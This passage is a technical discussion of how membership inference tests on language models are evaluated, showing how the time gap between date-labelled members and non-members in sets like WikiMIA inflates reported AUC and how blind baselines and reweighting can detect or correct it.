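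Cheng and colleagues counted two documents as versions of the same page if their edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) was less than 0.2 of the matched document's length. Suppose a test passage is 1,000 characters long, and the closest training document is an earlier revision of the same length that differs in 60 characters. Its ratio is 0.06, so it counts as a version of the same page. A thorough paraphrase probably would not, because far more of its characters would differ.

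| Rule for b(x, x′) = 1 | Earlier revision in training data | Paraphrase in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Every character is identical | Unseen | Unseen |
| Edit distance below 0.2 of the length | Seen | Unseen |
| Same information | Seen, if the edits were minor | Seen |

Date labels don't specify how closely a text must match the training data to count as seen, and WikiMIA in effect uses two different standards. It counts any revision of an old page as the same text when labeling members, but its non-member label relies on the event being new, which is meant to rule out even a paraphrase in the training data.

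A very loose rule, such as counting shared phrases, can label unseen texts as seen. Duan and colleagues measured the share of seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out texts that also occur in its training texts. For Wikipedia, the average was 32.5% in one part of their paper and 39.3% in another, and for GitHub code it was 76.9%. A rule that labels a text "seen" when half of its sequences match would relabel much of the held-out code.

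The choice of b also changes how well a test appears to work. In another experiment, Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member with a random one. At a threshold where the loss score flagged 10% of real non-members as members, it flagged none of the altered members. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with similar ones, it flagged 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts. The altered members therefore looked less like members than the real non-members did. They lower the AUC if b counts them as seen and raise it if b counts them as unseen, because they are very easy to tell from members. Real revisions probably have a smaller effect, because Wikipedia's editors write more natural sentences than a program that swaps tokens.

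### How false labels change the AUC

Once the definition is fixed, the effect of wrong labels on the AUC is easy to calculate if the errors are unrelated to the scores. Let a be the share of labelled members that are really non-members, b the share of labelled non-members that are really members (unrelated to the indicator b above), and A the AUC that the test would have with correct labels.

Pairing a random labelled member with a random labelled non-member gives one of four kinds of pair.

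| The labelled member is really a | The labelled non-member is really a | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Non-member | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Non-member | Non-member | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Member | Member | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Non-member | Member | ab | 1 − A |

In the middle two rows both texts have the same true status, so each is equally likely to score higher. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

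observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

If a = 0.2, b = 0.05 and the true AUC is 0.70, the observed AUC is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.65. Only the sum of a and b matters, so a 25% error rate among the members alone would lower the AUC by the same amount.

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, random labelling errors pull the AUC towards 0.5 but never past it. They can therefore make a working test look ineffective, but they can't explain a suspiciously high AUC.

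The formula can also roughly estimate how many labeling errors would explain a weak result. Yu and colleagues found AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60 on WikiMIA with models from 2024, while Min-K% Prob had averaged 0.72 on older models. If the true AUC for the newer models were also 0.72, a and b would have to add up to between 0.55 and 0.77. A few stray errors would not produce a sum that large, but it would be possible if the developers had trained on most of the 2023 pages.

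False non-members do more harm at a low false positive rate. With random errors, the observed rates at a given threshold are

observed TPR = (1 − a) · TPR + a · FPR

observed FPR = (1 − b) · FPR + b · TPR

Suppose a test has a true TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1%. With the same a and b as before, the observed TPR is 16.2% and the observed FPR is 1.95%. The observed FPR is nearly twice the true one because some of the "non-members" the test flags are members. To bring the observed FPR back to 1%, the tester has to raise the threshold, which lowers the TPR further.

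All of this assumes that a text wrongly labelled a member scores like any other non-member, and a text wrongly labelled a non-member scores like any other member. Real errors often depend on the text. For example, RedPajama's filters discarded unpredictable pages, so old pages that their dates wrongly label as members would tend to have a high loss and a low membership score. With a = 0.2, b = 0 and a true AUC of 0.70, the formula predicts an observed AUC of 0.66. If the false members score higher than a real non-member only 30% of the time, instead of the 50% the formula assumes, the observed AUC is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62.

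Labelling errors can also raise the AUC. If the false members score higher than real non-members 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.74, above the true value. This is plausible with date labels because the false members are as old as the true members. If a score is higher for older text, it will also rank the false members above the newer non-members, even though the model trained on neither. Even a model that had trained on none of the labelled members could produce an AUC well above 0.5. When the training data are public, a tester can search them and count the false labels, but correcting those labels would not remove the age difference between the two groups.

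## How the time gap raises reported AUC on Wikipedia

Even if every date label is correct, the time gap alone can produce a high AUC. A language model predicts text better when it is about people, events and terms that were common in its training data, and later text contains more new ones. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, so their training data did not include the name ChatGPT. A 2023 page that uses the name tends to get a higher loss than a similar page about Google Search. This effect does not depend on membership, since a 2018 page that the developer left out is also easy to predict when many other pages from those years mention the same people and events.

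Suppose five tokens in a 100-token passage name something new, and the model's loss on each is 10, compared with 4 for a familiar name. The passage's average loss rises by 5 × 6 / 100 = 0.3. Min-K% Prob averages only the 20 least probable tokens, so if those 20 include the five name tokens whether the name is new or familiar, its score falls by 5 × 6 / 20 = 1.5. Min-K% Prob also varies more from text to text, so the effect on the AUC is not five times as large.

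### Same-period and later non-members

Duan and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the non-members while keeping the model and the source of the members fixed. The members were Wikipedia pages from the Pile's training set, which come from a March 2020 dump. The same-period non-members were Wikipedia pages from the Pile's held-out test set. The later non-members were pages created between August 2023 and January 2024, with the title added at the top as in the Pile. The team sampled 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, used only texts of more than 100 words, and cut each to at most 200 words. Their main targets were the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, after about one pass through the data.

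| Score | 160M model, same period | 160M model, later pages | 12B model, same period | 12B model, later pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.504 | 0.643 | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.515 | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.488 | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| zlib | 0.514 | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.626 |

With same-period non-members, only the reference score on the 12B model is clearly above chance. At an FPR of 1%, none of the five scores identified more than 1% of that model's members, the rate expected from guessing. Using later non-members instead raised the 12B model's AUC by 0.08 to 0.22. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so these rises are too large to be sampling noise. With later non-members, the loss score has a higher AUC even on the 160M model than any score has on the 12B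 model with same-period non-members.

Same-period results are also weak for OLMo-7B, an open model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, as they are for Pythia. Duan and colleagues found AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50 on Wikipedia text from OLMo-7B's training and held-out data.

The time gap also changes how the tests rank. On the 12B model, the zlib score is second with same-period non-members and last with later ones, while Min-K% Prob moves from fourth to second. The AUCs are too close to rank the tests with same-period non-members, but range from 0.607 to 0.719 with later ones. Choosing a method by its AUC on a set with later non-members may therefore mean choosing the one most sensitive to dates.

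The WikiMIA paper reported that AUC rises with model size and attributed this to memorisation. In the table, the reference score's AUC rises by 0.064 from the smallest model to the largest when the non-members are from the same period as the members, and by 0.194 when they are later. Most of the second rise therefore has a cause other than memorisation. A plausible cause is that larger models have learned more about the world up to 2020, which widens the difference between old text and new.

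The reference score gained the most on the 12B model, even though subtracting a second model's loss is meant to cancel out a text's difficulty. Duan and colleagues suspect their choice of reference model, StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2. Its training data included RedPajama, whose Wikipedia dump is three years newer than the Pile's. On a page from late 2023, the target's loss L(x) rises more than the reference model's loss L_ref(x), so the score L_ref(x) − L(x) falls. A reference model with newer data than the target's can therefore make the score partly a test of a text's date. A reference model with data of about the same age as the target's should cancel more of this effect.

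### Unseen text against unseen text

Duan and colleagues could not establish that time shift alone explains the AUCs above 0.7 in earlier papers. They did not always have access to the exact non-members or the code for collecting them, and they could not compare members and non-members with LLaMA's training data because Meta had not released it.

*LLM Dataset Inference* describes a more conclusive control, which reuses WikiMIA's own non-members. The researchers kept these texts, which date from after the start of 2023, and replaced the presumed members with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set. The Pythia models had trained on neither group. A score that responded only to membership would have an AUC of 0.5 on this set, but Min-K% Prob reached 0.7, about the same as on the original WikiMIA. When the researchers compared the Pile's Wikipedia training text with its validation text,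 the AUC was close to 0.5.

So Min-K% Prob can reach an AUC of 0.7 on this kind of data even when the set contains no members. Dates may not account for all of it, because the two groups also differ in subject: WikiMIA's recent texts come from pages about events, while the Pile's validation set contains Wikipedia pages of every kind. *LLM Dataset Inference* also reports that the AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile's training and validation text, and recommends repeating every experiment on several random splits. A range that wide suggests that the subsets were small or happened to differ in content.

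A rough calculation shows that the control agrees with the results from Duan and colleagues. Assume that scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every group, that membership raises the mean score by m, and that an early date raises it by t. Then

AUC = Φ((m + t) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Min-K% Prob on the 12B model, the same-period AUC of 0.517 has t = 0 and gives m / (σ√2) = 0.04. The later-period AUC of 0.719 gives (m + t) / (σ√2) = 0.58. Membership therefore accounts for about 7% of the difference between the group means and the date for the rest. Taking m away leaves 0.54, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.70 for old unseen text against new unseen text, the figure that the control found. By the same calculation, membership accounts for about 9% of the difference for the loss score and 24% for the reference score.

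*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds similar controls for models that handle images as well as text. It swaps halves between two existing evaluation sets, so that all images in each new set have the same membership status but the two halves still differ in content. On the original sets, a small image classifier that never queried the target models usually outperformed the membership tests.

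### Thresholds set on later text

The time gap also distorts the false positive rate. Using the 12B model's scores, Duan and colleagues chose thresholds that wrongly flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of the later non-members as members. They then applied those thresholds to the same-period non-members from the Pile. The percentages below are the shares of those same-period non-members wrongly flagged, which would be 1%, 5% and 10% if the false positive rates were the same for both groups. Each range covers the loss, reference, Min-K% Prob and zlib scores.

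| Later non-members used to set the threshold | Set for 1% | Set for 5% | Set for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers from August 2020 | 3.2–4.5% | 12.6–13.8% | 20.2–24.6% |
| arXiv papers from June 2023 | 5.5–9.4% | 14.1–22.7% | 22.2–37.3% |
| Wikipedia pages from August 2023 onwards | 7.5–10.3% | 17.6–24.3% | 22.8–35.0% |

Suppose a publisher uses Min-K% Prob to test 1,000 old articles that the model never trained on, with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on later Wikipedia pages. The publisher would expect about 10 false positives, but would get about 103 if the articles score like the Pile's unseen Wikipedia pages.

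Duan and colleagues point out that telling members from later text is still a realistic task with practical uses. For example, someone who wants to know roughly when a model's training data end needs a score that varies with the date of the text. But this task differs from the standard membership game, and good results on it are weak evidence of how well a test will do on old text that the developer left out. Copyright claims and contamination checks usually depend on how well the test handles such text.

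### The gap month by month

Duan and colleagues used arXiv papers, which have exact submission dates, to test whether a longer gap has a larger effect. The members were papers from the Pile, all posted before July 2020. The non-members came from one month at a time, in seven steps from August 2020 to June 2023. With the 12B model, the AUC generally rose as the non-members got newer, from 0.723 for August 2020 to 0.795 for June 2023.

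The AUC was already high when the non-members came from August 2020, just after the cutoff. The best AUC on arXiv was 0.555 with same-period non-members and about 0.17 higher with those from August 2020. Moving to later months over the next three years added only 0.07. The time gap is large even for August 2020, because the members span many years and the typical member is much older than July 2020. Differences in collection may also contribute. The Pile's builders used arXiv's bulk download and Duan and colleagues used its API, although they believe both give the same papers.

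### N-gram overlap as an explanation

Duan and colleagues interpret time shift as a fall in n-gram overlap, the share of a text's n-word sequences that also occur in the training data. Text that repeats familiar sequences is easier to predict, so non-members with low overlap are easier to tell from members. Average 7-gram overlap with the Pile falls from 32.5% or 39.3% for the same-period Wikipedia pages to 13.9% for the later ones. The paper gives both same-period figures, but 32.5% is probably correct, since 39.3% also appears twice as the average for arXiv.

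The effect of overlap on the AUC was tested without a time gap. When same-period non-members were limited to those with a 7-gram overlap of at most 20%, every AUC on the 12B model rose.

| Score on Wikipedia | All same-period non-members | Same period, overlap of 20% or less | Later pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
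| zlib | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The effect was even larger on some other sources. The loss score's AUC rose from 0.506 to 0.780 on biomedical papers from PubMed Central, and the zlib score's rose from 0.690 to 0.908 on GitHub code. Duan and colleagues do not recommend filtering non-members this way, because the filter selects the texts least like the training data and so breaks the rule that members and non-members come from the same distribution. A tester who removes high-overlap non-members to make sure the rest are unseen can therefore inflate the AUC without using any dates.

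Selecting low-overlap pages raised the loss score's AUC almost as much as using later pages did, but it raised the reference score's AUC less than half as much. Unusual old text is hard to predict for the reference model too, so much of the difficulty cancels out, whereas later text was harder mainly for the older target model. Low overlap alone can therefore raise an AUC, but it doesn't reproduce all the effects of a time gap.

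The arXiv results show a similar pattern. Average overlap was 39.3% for same-period papers and 22.7% for those from August 2020, which fits the first large jump in AUC. For papers from June 2023, overlap was only slightly lower, at 20.5%, but AUC had risen by another 0.07. Duan and colleagues say that such a small change in overlap does not clearly explain the later rise. They suggest that changing topics, such as the growth of research on language models, may also contribute, along with tokens that indicate a paper's age, such as dates, new references and new terms.

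Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between overlap and AUC in thousands of experiments on Pythia models, using training and held-out text from the Pile. They correlated each split's AUC with the 7-gram overlap between its members and non-members. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.19 over ten tests. It was −0.13 for the loss score and −0.20 for Min-K% Prob. The strongest was −0.48, for Min-K%++, a variant that rescales each token's log-probability by the mean and spread of the model's predictions at that position. The negative sign supports the overlap account, but overlap evidently explains only a small part of the variation in AUC. Their measure is also cruder, because it counts sequences shared by the two samples and ignores the rest of the training data.

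Any property that makes one group easier to predict can have the same effect. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu and colleagues scored seen and unseen texts from different parts of the Pile by Pythia-6.9B's perplexity on the first 200 tokens. Seen and unseen texts from the same source were about equally predictable. The average perplexity was 7.9 for seen arXiv papers and 8.0 for unseen ones, and 13.2 for seen YouTube subtitles and 12.7 for unseen ones. When the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, the AUC was high if the seen texts came from the more predictable source and low if they came from the less predictable one. A time gap raises the AUC on Wikipedia because the later pages, which are the non-members, are harder to predict.

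### Newer models

Later experiments show the same pattern on commercial models, although their training data isn't available to check the labels. Hallinan and colleagues give the model the first half of a text, usually sample 50 continuations, and measure how much of the real second half is covered by word sequences that also appear in the continuations. The test needs no token probabilities, so it works on models such as GPT-4. They ran it on WikiMIA-24 and on their own set of page summaries from 2016 paired with later versions, so that both groups in that set cover the same subjects. They kept only pairs that differed by at least a set number of edits and by no more than 20% in length.

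| Model and score | WikiMIA-24 | Paired versions of the same pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125), n-gram coverage | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, n-gram coverage | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, n-gram coverage | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, n-gram coverage | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-65B, n-gram coverage | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-65B, Min-K% Prob | 0.76 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o appear far more exposed to membership tests than GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA-24, but slightly less exposed on the paired versions. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's more recent models are more robust, but only the paired results support this.

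Removing the difference in subject probably explains only part of the fall in AUC. An edited summary keeps some of its old wording, so the model may have trained on much of a summary labelled as a non-member. The 2016 version may also be missing from the training data, if the developer used a later dump. Both problems push the AUC towards 0.5, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.57 overstates the effect of the time gap by an unknown amount. Two of the six results hardly changed, which suggests that n-gram coverage on those models depends less on the subject of the page.

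The LLaMA results also show how AUC changed with a longer gap. WikiMIA and WikiMIA-24 both take members from before 2017, but the non-members in WikiMIA-24 start 14 months later. Min-K% Prob's AUC was 0.05 or 0.06 higher on WikiMIA-24 for all four sizes of LLaMA. The reference score's AUC did not rise for any of the three sizes Hallinan and colleagues report. They apparently used LLaMA-7B as the reference model, since it is the only size without a reference score. Its training data are as old as those of the larger LLaMA models, which would explain why the effect of the extra 14 months cancelled out.

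A mismatch between the groups does not always raise the AUC. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, on two versions of an evaluation set. In one, they matched the members to the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and text quality. In the other, they kept the same non-members but drew members at random, matching only the number and total length of the texts. For each of the 14 tests they compared, the AUC differed significantly between the two versions on at least three of seven kinds of text, and the largest difference was 0.42.

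Whether AUC rose or fell depended on the test and the text. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of a perplexity score by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. Date, quality and vocabulary could all differ, so these figures can't be attributed to time alone. Shi and colleagues could not include Wikipedia because they had no unseen pages from the same source to compare with the members.

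## Testing a date-labelled set without using the model

A tester can look for differences between the two groups before running any membership test. The usual way is to train an ordinary text classifier to separate the presumed members from the presumed non-members, without querying the target model. Researchers call this a blind baseline. If both groups came from the same distribution, the classifier's AUC would be about 0.5 on texts it had not trained on. A clearly higher AUC means the groups differ in some way unrelated to the model.

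*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) and a preprint by Meeus and colleagues independently applied the idea to published evaluation sets. The two preprints came out within a week of each other, and the procedure below combines their methods.

### Building a blind baseline

1. Keep related texts on the same side of every split. This applies to all passages from one author or book, and to all lengths and paraphrases of one Wikipedia page.
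2. Set aside 20% of the members and 20% of the non-members for evaluation. Use the rest for training.
3. Extract every date from each text with a search pattern and find the latest one. Call the text a member if that date falls before a threshold, such as the start of 2023.
4. Train a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the number of times each word occurs in a text and ignores word order.
5. Select rare n-grams greedily. For every sequence of one to five words, divide the share of training members that contain it by the share of training non-members that contain it. Take the sequence with the highest ratio, then the next, until the chosen sequences together flag as many training non-members as the target FPR allows. Call a held-out text a member if it contains any of them.
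6. Score the held-out texts, repeat with new random splits, and report the average and the spread. Use the same measures as for the membership test, so that the numbers are comparable.

The date rule works because a text seldom mentions a specific date in its own future, so the latest date it mentions is roughly the earliest it could have been written. The rule needs no training, only the date at which the non-members begin. It fails on new texts that mention only much earlier dates, such as a 2023 page about a medieval battle.

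A bag-of-words classifier can pick up any difference in vocabulary, and it usually gives the best AUC. The greedy method is better at a low FPR, where a few telltale phrases matter more than average differences. Many n-grams occur in one or two members and no non-members, which makes their member-to-non-member ratio infinite, so requiring a minimum number of occurrences is sensible.

Meeus and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the output of many small decision trees. The features were counts of single words that occur in at least 5% of the training documents. The forest had 500 trees with a maximum depth of two, so each tree classifies a text using at most two of these counts, such as how often "2023" occurs. Each final branch had to contain at least ten training texts. They trained on 80% of the documents, tested on the other 20%, and averaged five runs with equal numbers of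 members and non-members. These settings make it hard for the classifier to memorise individual texts, but they also make it weak, because it ignores word order and rarer words.

The test needs repeated splits because the sets are small. A 20% split of the 32-token version of WikiMIA leaves about 155 texts for evaluation, and the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is then almost 0.05. A single split could easily give 0.57 by chance. Das and colleagues aggregated their results over ten folds for this reason. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split reuses the same texts, so the spread between runs understates the uncertainty.

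For a borderline result, a tester can shuffle the member labels, retrain the classifier and repeat this many times to see which AUCs arise by chance. Retraining is important, as simulations in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) show for classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. When there was no real difference, a test that retrained the classifier after each shuffle gave a false alarm 2% of the time, while resampling the texts and keeping the trained classifier fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time.

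### WikiMIA and BookMIA

The random forest from Meeus and colleagues gave these results on four of the sets described earlier.

| Set | Blind AUC | Some of the most predictive words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.988 | 2014, 2023, 2022 |
| WikiMIA, 128 tokens | 0.994 | 2014, 2023, 2022, was |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon, hadn |
| StackMIAsub | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |
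| ArXivMIA | 0.596 | training, mathbb, github |

On WikiMIA, the classifier separates the groups almost perfectly using 32 tokens of text. The pages are about events, so they nearly always contain a date, and the years are the most predictive words.

Das and colleagues compared blind methods with Min-K%++, the best membership test then reported on WikiMIA. At a false positive rate of 5%, Min-K%++ identified 43.2% of members, the date rule alone 52.3%, and a bag-of-words classifier 94.7%.

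Comparing the bag-of-words classifier with a score such as the loss may be unfair, because the classifier learns from hundreds of labelled texts and the score uses no labels. The date rule avoids this problem because it isn't trained. It uses only the fact that WikiMIA's non-members begin in 2023, yet it identified more members than Min-K%++ did with access to a model's token probabilities.

The evidence from BookMIA is less clear. Its most predictive "words" include fragments of contractions such as "didn't" and "wasn't", which Meeus and colleagues attribute to formatting differences between the older and newer books. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.914, above the 0.88 that Min-K% Prob had reached on GPT-3. However, BookMIA contains 100 snippets from each book. If snippets from the same book appear in both the classifier's training and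 evaluation data, the classifier can learn the characters' names and recognise the book, which would work even if the books had been assigned to the seen and unseen groups at random.

When Das and colleagues kept every author on one side of the split, the blind AUC fell to 0.803. This is the better estimate of the difference between the groups, and it is lower than Min-K% Prob's 0.88. The headline result, that a blind classifier beats the best attack on BookMIA, therefore depends on letting the classifier see other passages by the same authors. The groups are still easy to tell apart without that help, so the 0.88 can't be read as a measure of membership detection. Some real signal is likely, though, because the model's developer had demonstrably trained on the member books.

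Grouping is also necessary for sets that pair an old and a new version of the same page, but for the opposite reason. If the old version is in the training part with the label "member", a classifier may label the new version a member too because both cover the same subject. Splitting such pairs can therefore lower the blind AUC and hide a real difference.

### ArXivMIA and StackMIA

Although ArXivMIA's abstracts rarely mention dates, the classifier still reached 0.596. Its most predictive words suggest a change in research topics, with recent abstracts mentioning "training" and "github" more often, so removing years from a set's texts would not be enough to remove the time shift. On StackMIAsub, the most predictive words are "magnetic", "people" and "surface", which suggests that the two groups cover a different mix of subjects.

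An AUC of 0.6 is large compared with the signal that a membership test can be expected to find, even though it is far below 0.99. The strong attack that Hayes and colleagues built with thousands of retrained models reached only 0.55 to 0.70. On ArXivMIA, Liu and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.603 for a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations. They trained the probe on a copy of the target model that they had fine-tuned to memorise a set of documents, then applied it to the target model. The next best test had an AUC of 0.559. The probe's result is practically the same as the blind AUC of 0.596, which had a standard deviation of 0.037 across runs.

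The later Wikipedia pages that Duan and colleagues collected fall between these sets and WikiMIA. Das and colleagues reached a blind AUC of 0.799 on them with greedy n-gram selection, against 0.796 for the best membership score. The 0.003 difference is well within the sampling noise, although they count it as another case of a blind method outperforming an attack. The two results are practically equal, which is enough to make the attack's score uninformative about membership.

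### Newer text and image sets

In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) repeated the test in December 2025 on newer sets, including some for models that handle images. For images, they extracted simple statistics such as colour histograms and texture patterns. They gave these to a small classifier and averaged its results over five folds.

| Set | Blind AUC | Best reported attack AUC |
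|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| WikiMIA-2024 Hard | 0.577 | 0.640 |
| VL-MIA text, 32 tokens | 0.849 | 0.962 |
| VL-MIA text, 64 tokens | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| VL-MIA Flickr images | 0.991 | 0.942 |
| VL-MIA DALL-E images | 0.999 | 0.840 |

Hallinan and colleagues had warned that WikiMIA-24 probably inherits WikiMIA's time shift, and the blind AUC of 0.999 confirms this. The best attack on it, MIA-Tuner, fine-tunes a language model on texts labelled as members and non-members. Its score of 0.998 is unsurprising, because an attack trained on these labels can learn the difference between 2016 and 2024 text directly, as a blind classifier does.

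For WikiMIA-2024 Hard, Hallinan and colleagues paired 2016 page summaries with later versions of the same summaries. Pairing lowered the blind AUC to 0.577, with a spread of 0.025, so it removed most of the shift that a simple classifier can find. The image sets in VL-MIA, a collection for testing vision-language models, have a different problem from WikiMIA's. Some of the non-member images come from an image generator, and a colour histogram can help to tell them from photographs.

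On three of the sets in the table, the attack has a clearly higher AUC than the blind classifier. This is good evidence of membership detection only if the blind classifier found every difference between the groups, which a simple classifier rarely does.

### When the blind AUC is near 0.5

A blind AUC is a lower bound on how well someone could separate the groups without the model. Meeus and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated classifier might find a difference that theirs misses. Word counts don't capture word order, and a rare word may distinguish a few texts perfectly while hardly affecting the average. Project Gutenberg's e-books, for example, contain standard notices whose wording and web links changed over the years for reasons unrelated to the books.

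In LAION-MI, a difference between members and non-members survived a deliberate attempt to remove it. LAION-MI is a set of captioned images for testing models trained on the LAION image collection. The builders took the non-members from a multilingual version of LAION and machine-translated their captions into English. They then trained a classifier on the captions and kept a subset in which members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average.

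Das and colleagues looked at individual characters. The non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space, occurs in 0.3% of the members' captions and in none of the non-members', because the translation program never produces it. Some members' captions also contain stray Cyrillic letters. Greedy selection of character sequences identified 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1%, while the best membership test identified 2.5%.

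The AUC would hardly reveal this. A yes-or-no rule has an AUC of

0.5 + (TPR − FPR) / 2 = 0.5 + (0.089 − 0.01) / 2 ≈ 0.54

so a rule that catches members nine times as often as it misfires looks close to chance by this measure. Anyone who reports a membership test's TPR at a low FPR should therefore report the blind baseline's TPR at the same FPR.

The result also depends on which features the test uses. Emelyanov and colleagues ran their image classifier on LAION-MI and identified 1.1% of members at an FPR of 1%, which is about chance. They describe the set as mostly unaffected by distribution shift. That description holds for the images and the features they tried, but a membership test that also uses the captions can still exploit the difference that Das and colleagues found.

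### When the blind AUC is high

If a classifier that never queries the model separates members from non-members as well as a membership test does, neither the test's AUC nor any ranking of tests on that set can be attributed to membership. In *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, Suri and Maini (2025) raise this problem about that paper's attack, which its developers tested on PatentMIA, where members and non-members have different filing dates. They conclude that the attack's reported advantage does not hold up.

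A test can detect membership even on a set with a high blind AUC. A program that looked up each text in the training data would have an AUC of 1 on WikiMIA, where the blind AUC is 0.99. Meeus and colleagues warn that if a new test must beat the blind baseline, people could wrongly conclude that the model has memorised nothing, because hardly any test can beat 0.99.

In Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reference score's AUC was just below the blind AUC of 0.799 when the non-members were later texts. It stayed above chance when the non-members came from the same period as the members, so the score did detect a little membership. The loss score detected almost none. The blind AUC is the same for both scores because it depends only on the texts, so it can't show how much of a given score's AUC comes from the time shift. Subtracting it from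 an attack's AUC gives a number with no clear meaning.

### Looking for membership signal despite the shift

Developers of membership tests can reply that their method never reads the dates. *AttenMIA* (2026), for instance, uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next. The paper reports that attention is more concentrated when the model processes WikiMIA's members than when it processes non-members, and that it changes more when tokens are removed. It interprets both differences as signs of memorisation.

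The reply is right that a particular test may not use the information a blind classifier finds in the text. But dates can affect a test that doesn't look for them. The unfamiliar names and years that raise the loss could plausibly change the attention pattern too. Whether a test responds to membership is therefore an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence can help answer it.

The control in *LLM Dataset Inference* gives the most direct evidence. It runs the membership test on old and new texts that the model never trained on. If the AUC stays high, as it did for Min-K% Prob, the test is detecting something other than membership.

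Another option is to keep the texts and change the model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables. It repeats the audit on a model with entirely different pretraining data, keeps the original member labels, and counts only the target model's extra accuracy as a sign of membership. The paper also calls this a blind baseline, although it queries a model.

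A suitable substitute for a target language model is hard to find. It must not have been trained on the members, but its training data should cover each period as well as the target's does, because a model with older or newer data responds differently to dates. Few models were trained without Wikipedia text, and even FalconRW's training data included copies of Wikipedia pages.

The same test can also be run on a set without a time gap. The linear probe that had an AUC of 0.603 on ArXivMIA had 0.698 on WikiMIA with Pythia-2.8B. Liu and colleagues also tried it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, with seen and unseen questions from the same dataset. Braun notes that the AUC there was 0.540 for questions the model had seen once and 0.519 for questions it had seen twice. A real signal should grow with repetition, so both figures look like chance.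 This suggests that much of the 0.698 came from the time shift, though the comparison isn't exact because text from an old Wikipedia page may have appeared in the training data many more times than the benchmark questions did.

### Correcting for the shift with a blind classifier

Instead of treating the blind classifier as a rival, a tester can use it to adjust the evaluation. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, borrow a method from medical research, where doctors often have to compare treated and untreated patients who differ in age or health. Let π(x) be the blind classifier's estimate of the probability that text x is a member. Each non-member then receives the weight

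w(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x))

The tester weights each non-member by the classifier's odds that it is a member. With equal numbers in both groups, Bayes' rule makes these odds equal to the ratio P(x | member) / P(x | non-member). Non-members that resemble members count for more, so the weighted non-members have the same mix of texts as the members. The tester then computes the AUC with these weights. Any remaining difference in scores should come from membership, provided the classifier has captured every difference between the two groups' texts that affects the score.

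Even and colleagues checked this in a case where they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-70m, on half of a collection of titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. They used titles from the second Trump administration, which differ strongly in language, as non-members. The loss score's raw AUC was above 0.95. Weighting reduced it to about 0.6, the same as when the non-members were the unused half of the Biden titles. In another test, with an image classifier and a smaller artificial shift, weighting reduced the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, and the reference value was 0.65.

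The fine-tuning result supports the developers' reply in one respect, because a set with a very large shift still had a real signal of 0.6. It also shows how misleading the raw figure was. On the pretrained model Pythia-12b, the correction left little signal in the three Pile subsets whose groups differed most.

The method requires overlap, so every kind of text found among the members must also have some chance of appearing among the non-members. A non-member with π = 0.9 has a weight of 9 and one with π = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11, so the first counts as much as 81 texts like the second. On WikiMIA, the classifier from Das and colleagues identified 94.7% of members at a threshold that misclassified only 5% of non-members, or about 19 texts in the 32-token version. After weighting, those 19 texts would have to represent almost all of the members. Their scores would largely determine the result,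 and replacing a few of the texts could change it completely.

Even and colleagues also describe a correction that avoids extreme weights. A model is fitted to the non-members to predict the membership score from the content of the text, and the test is whether members score higher than predicted. This still requires overlap between members and non-members, because fitting a model to text from 2023 gives little basis for predicting how an unseen page from 2014 would score.

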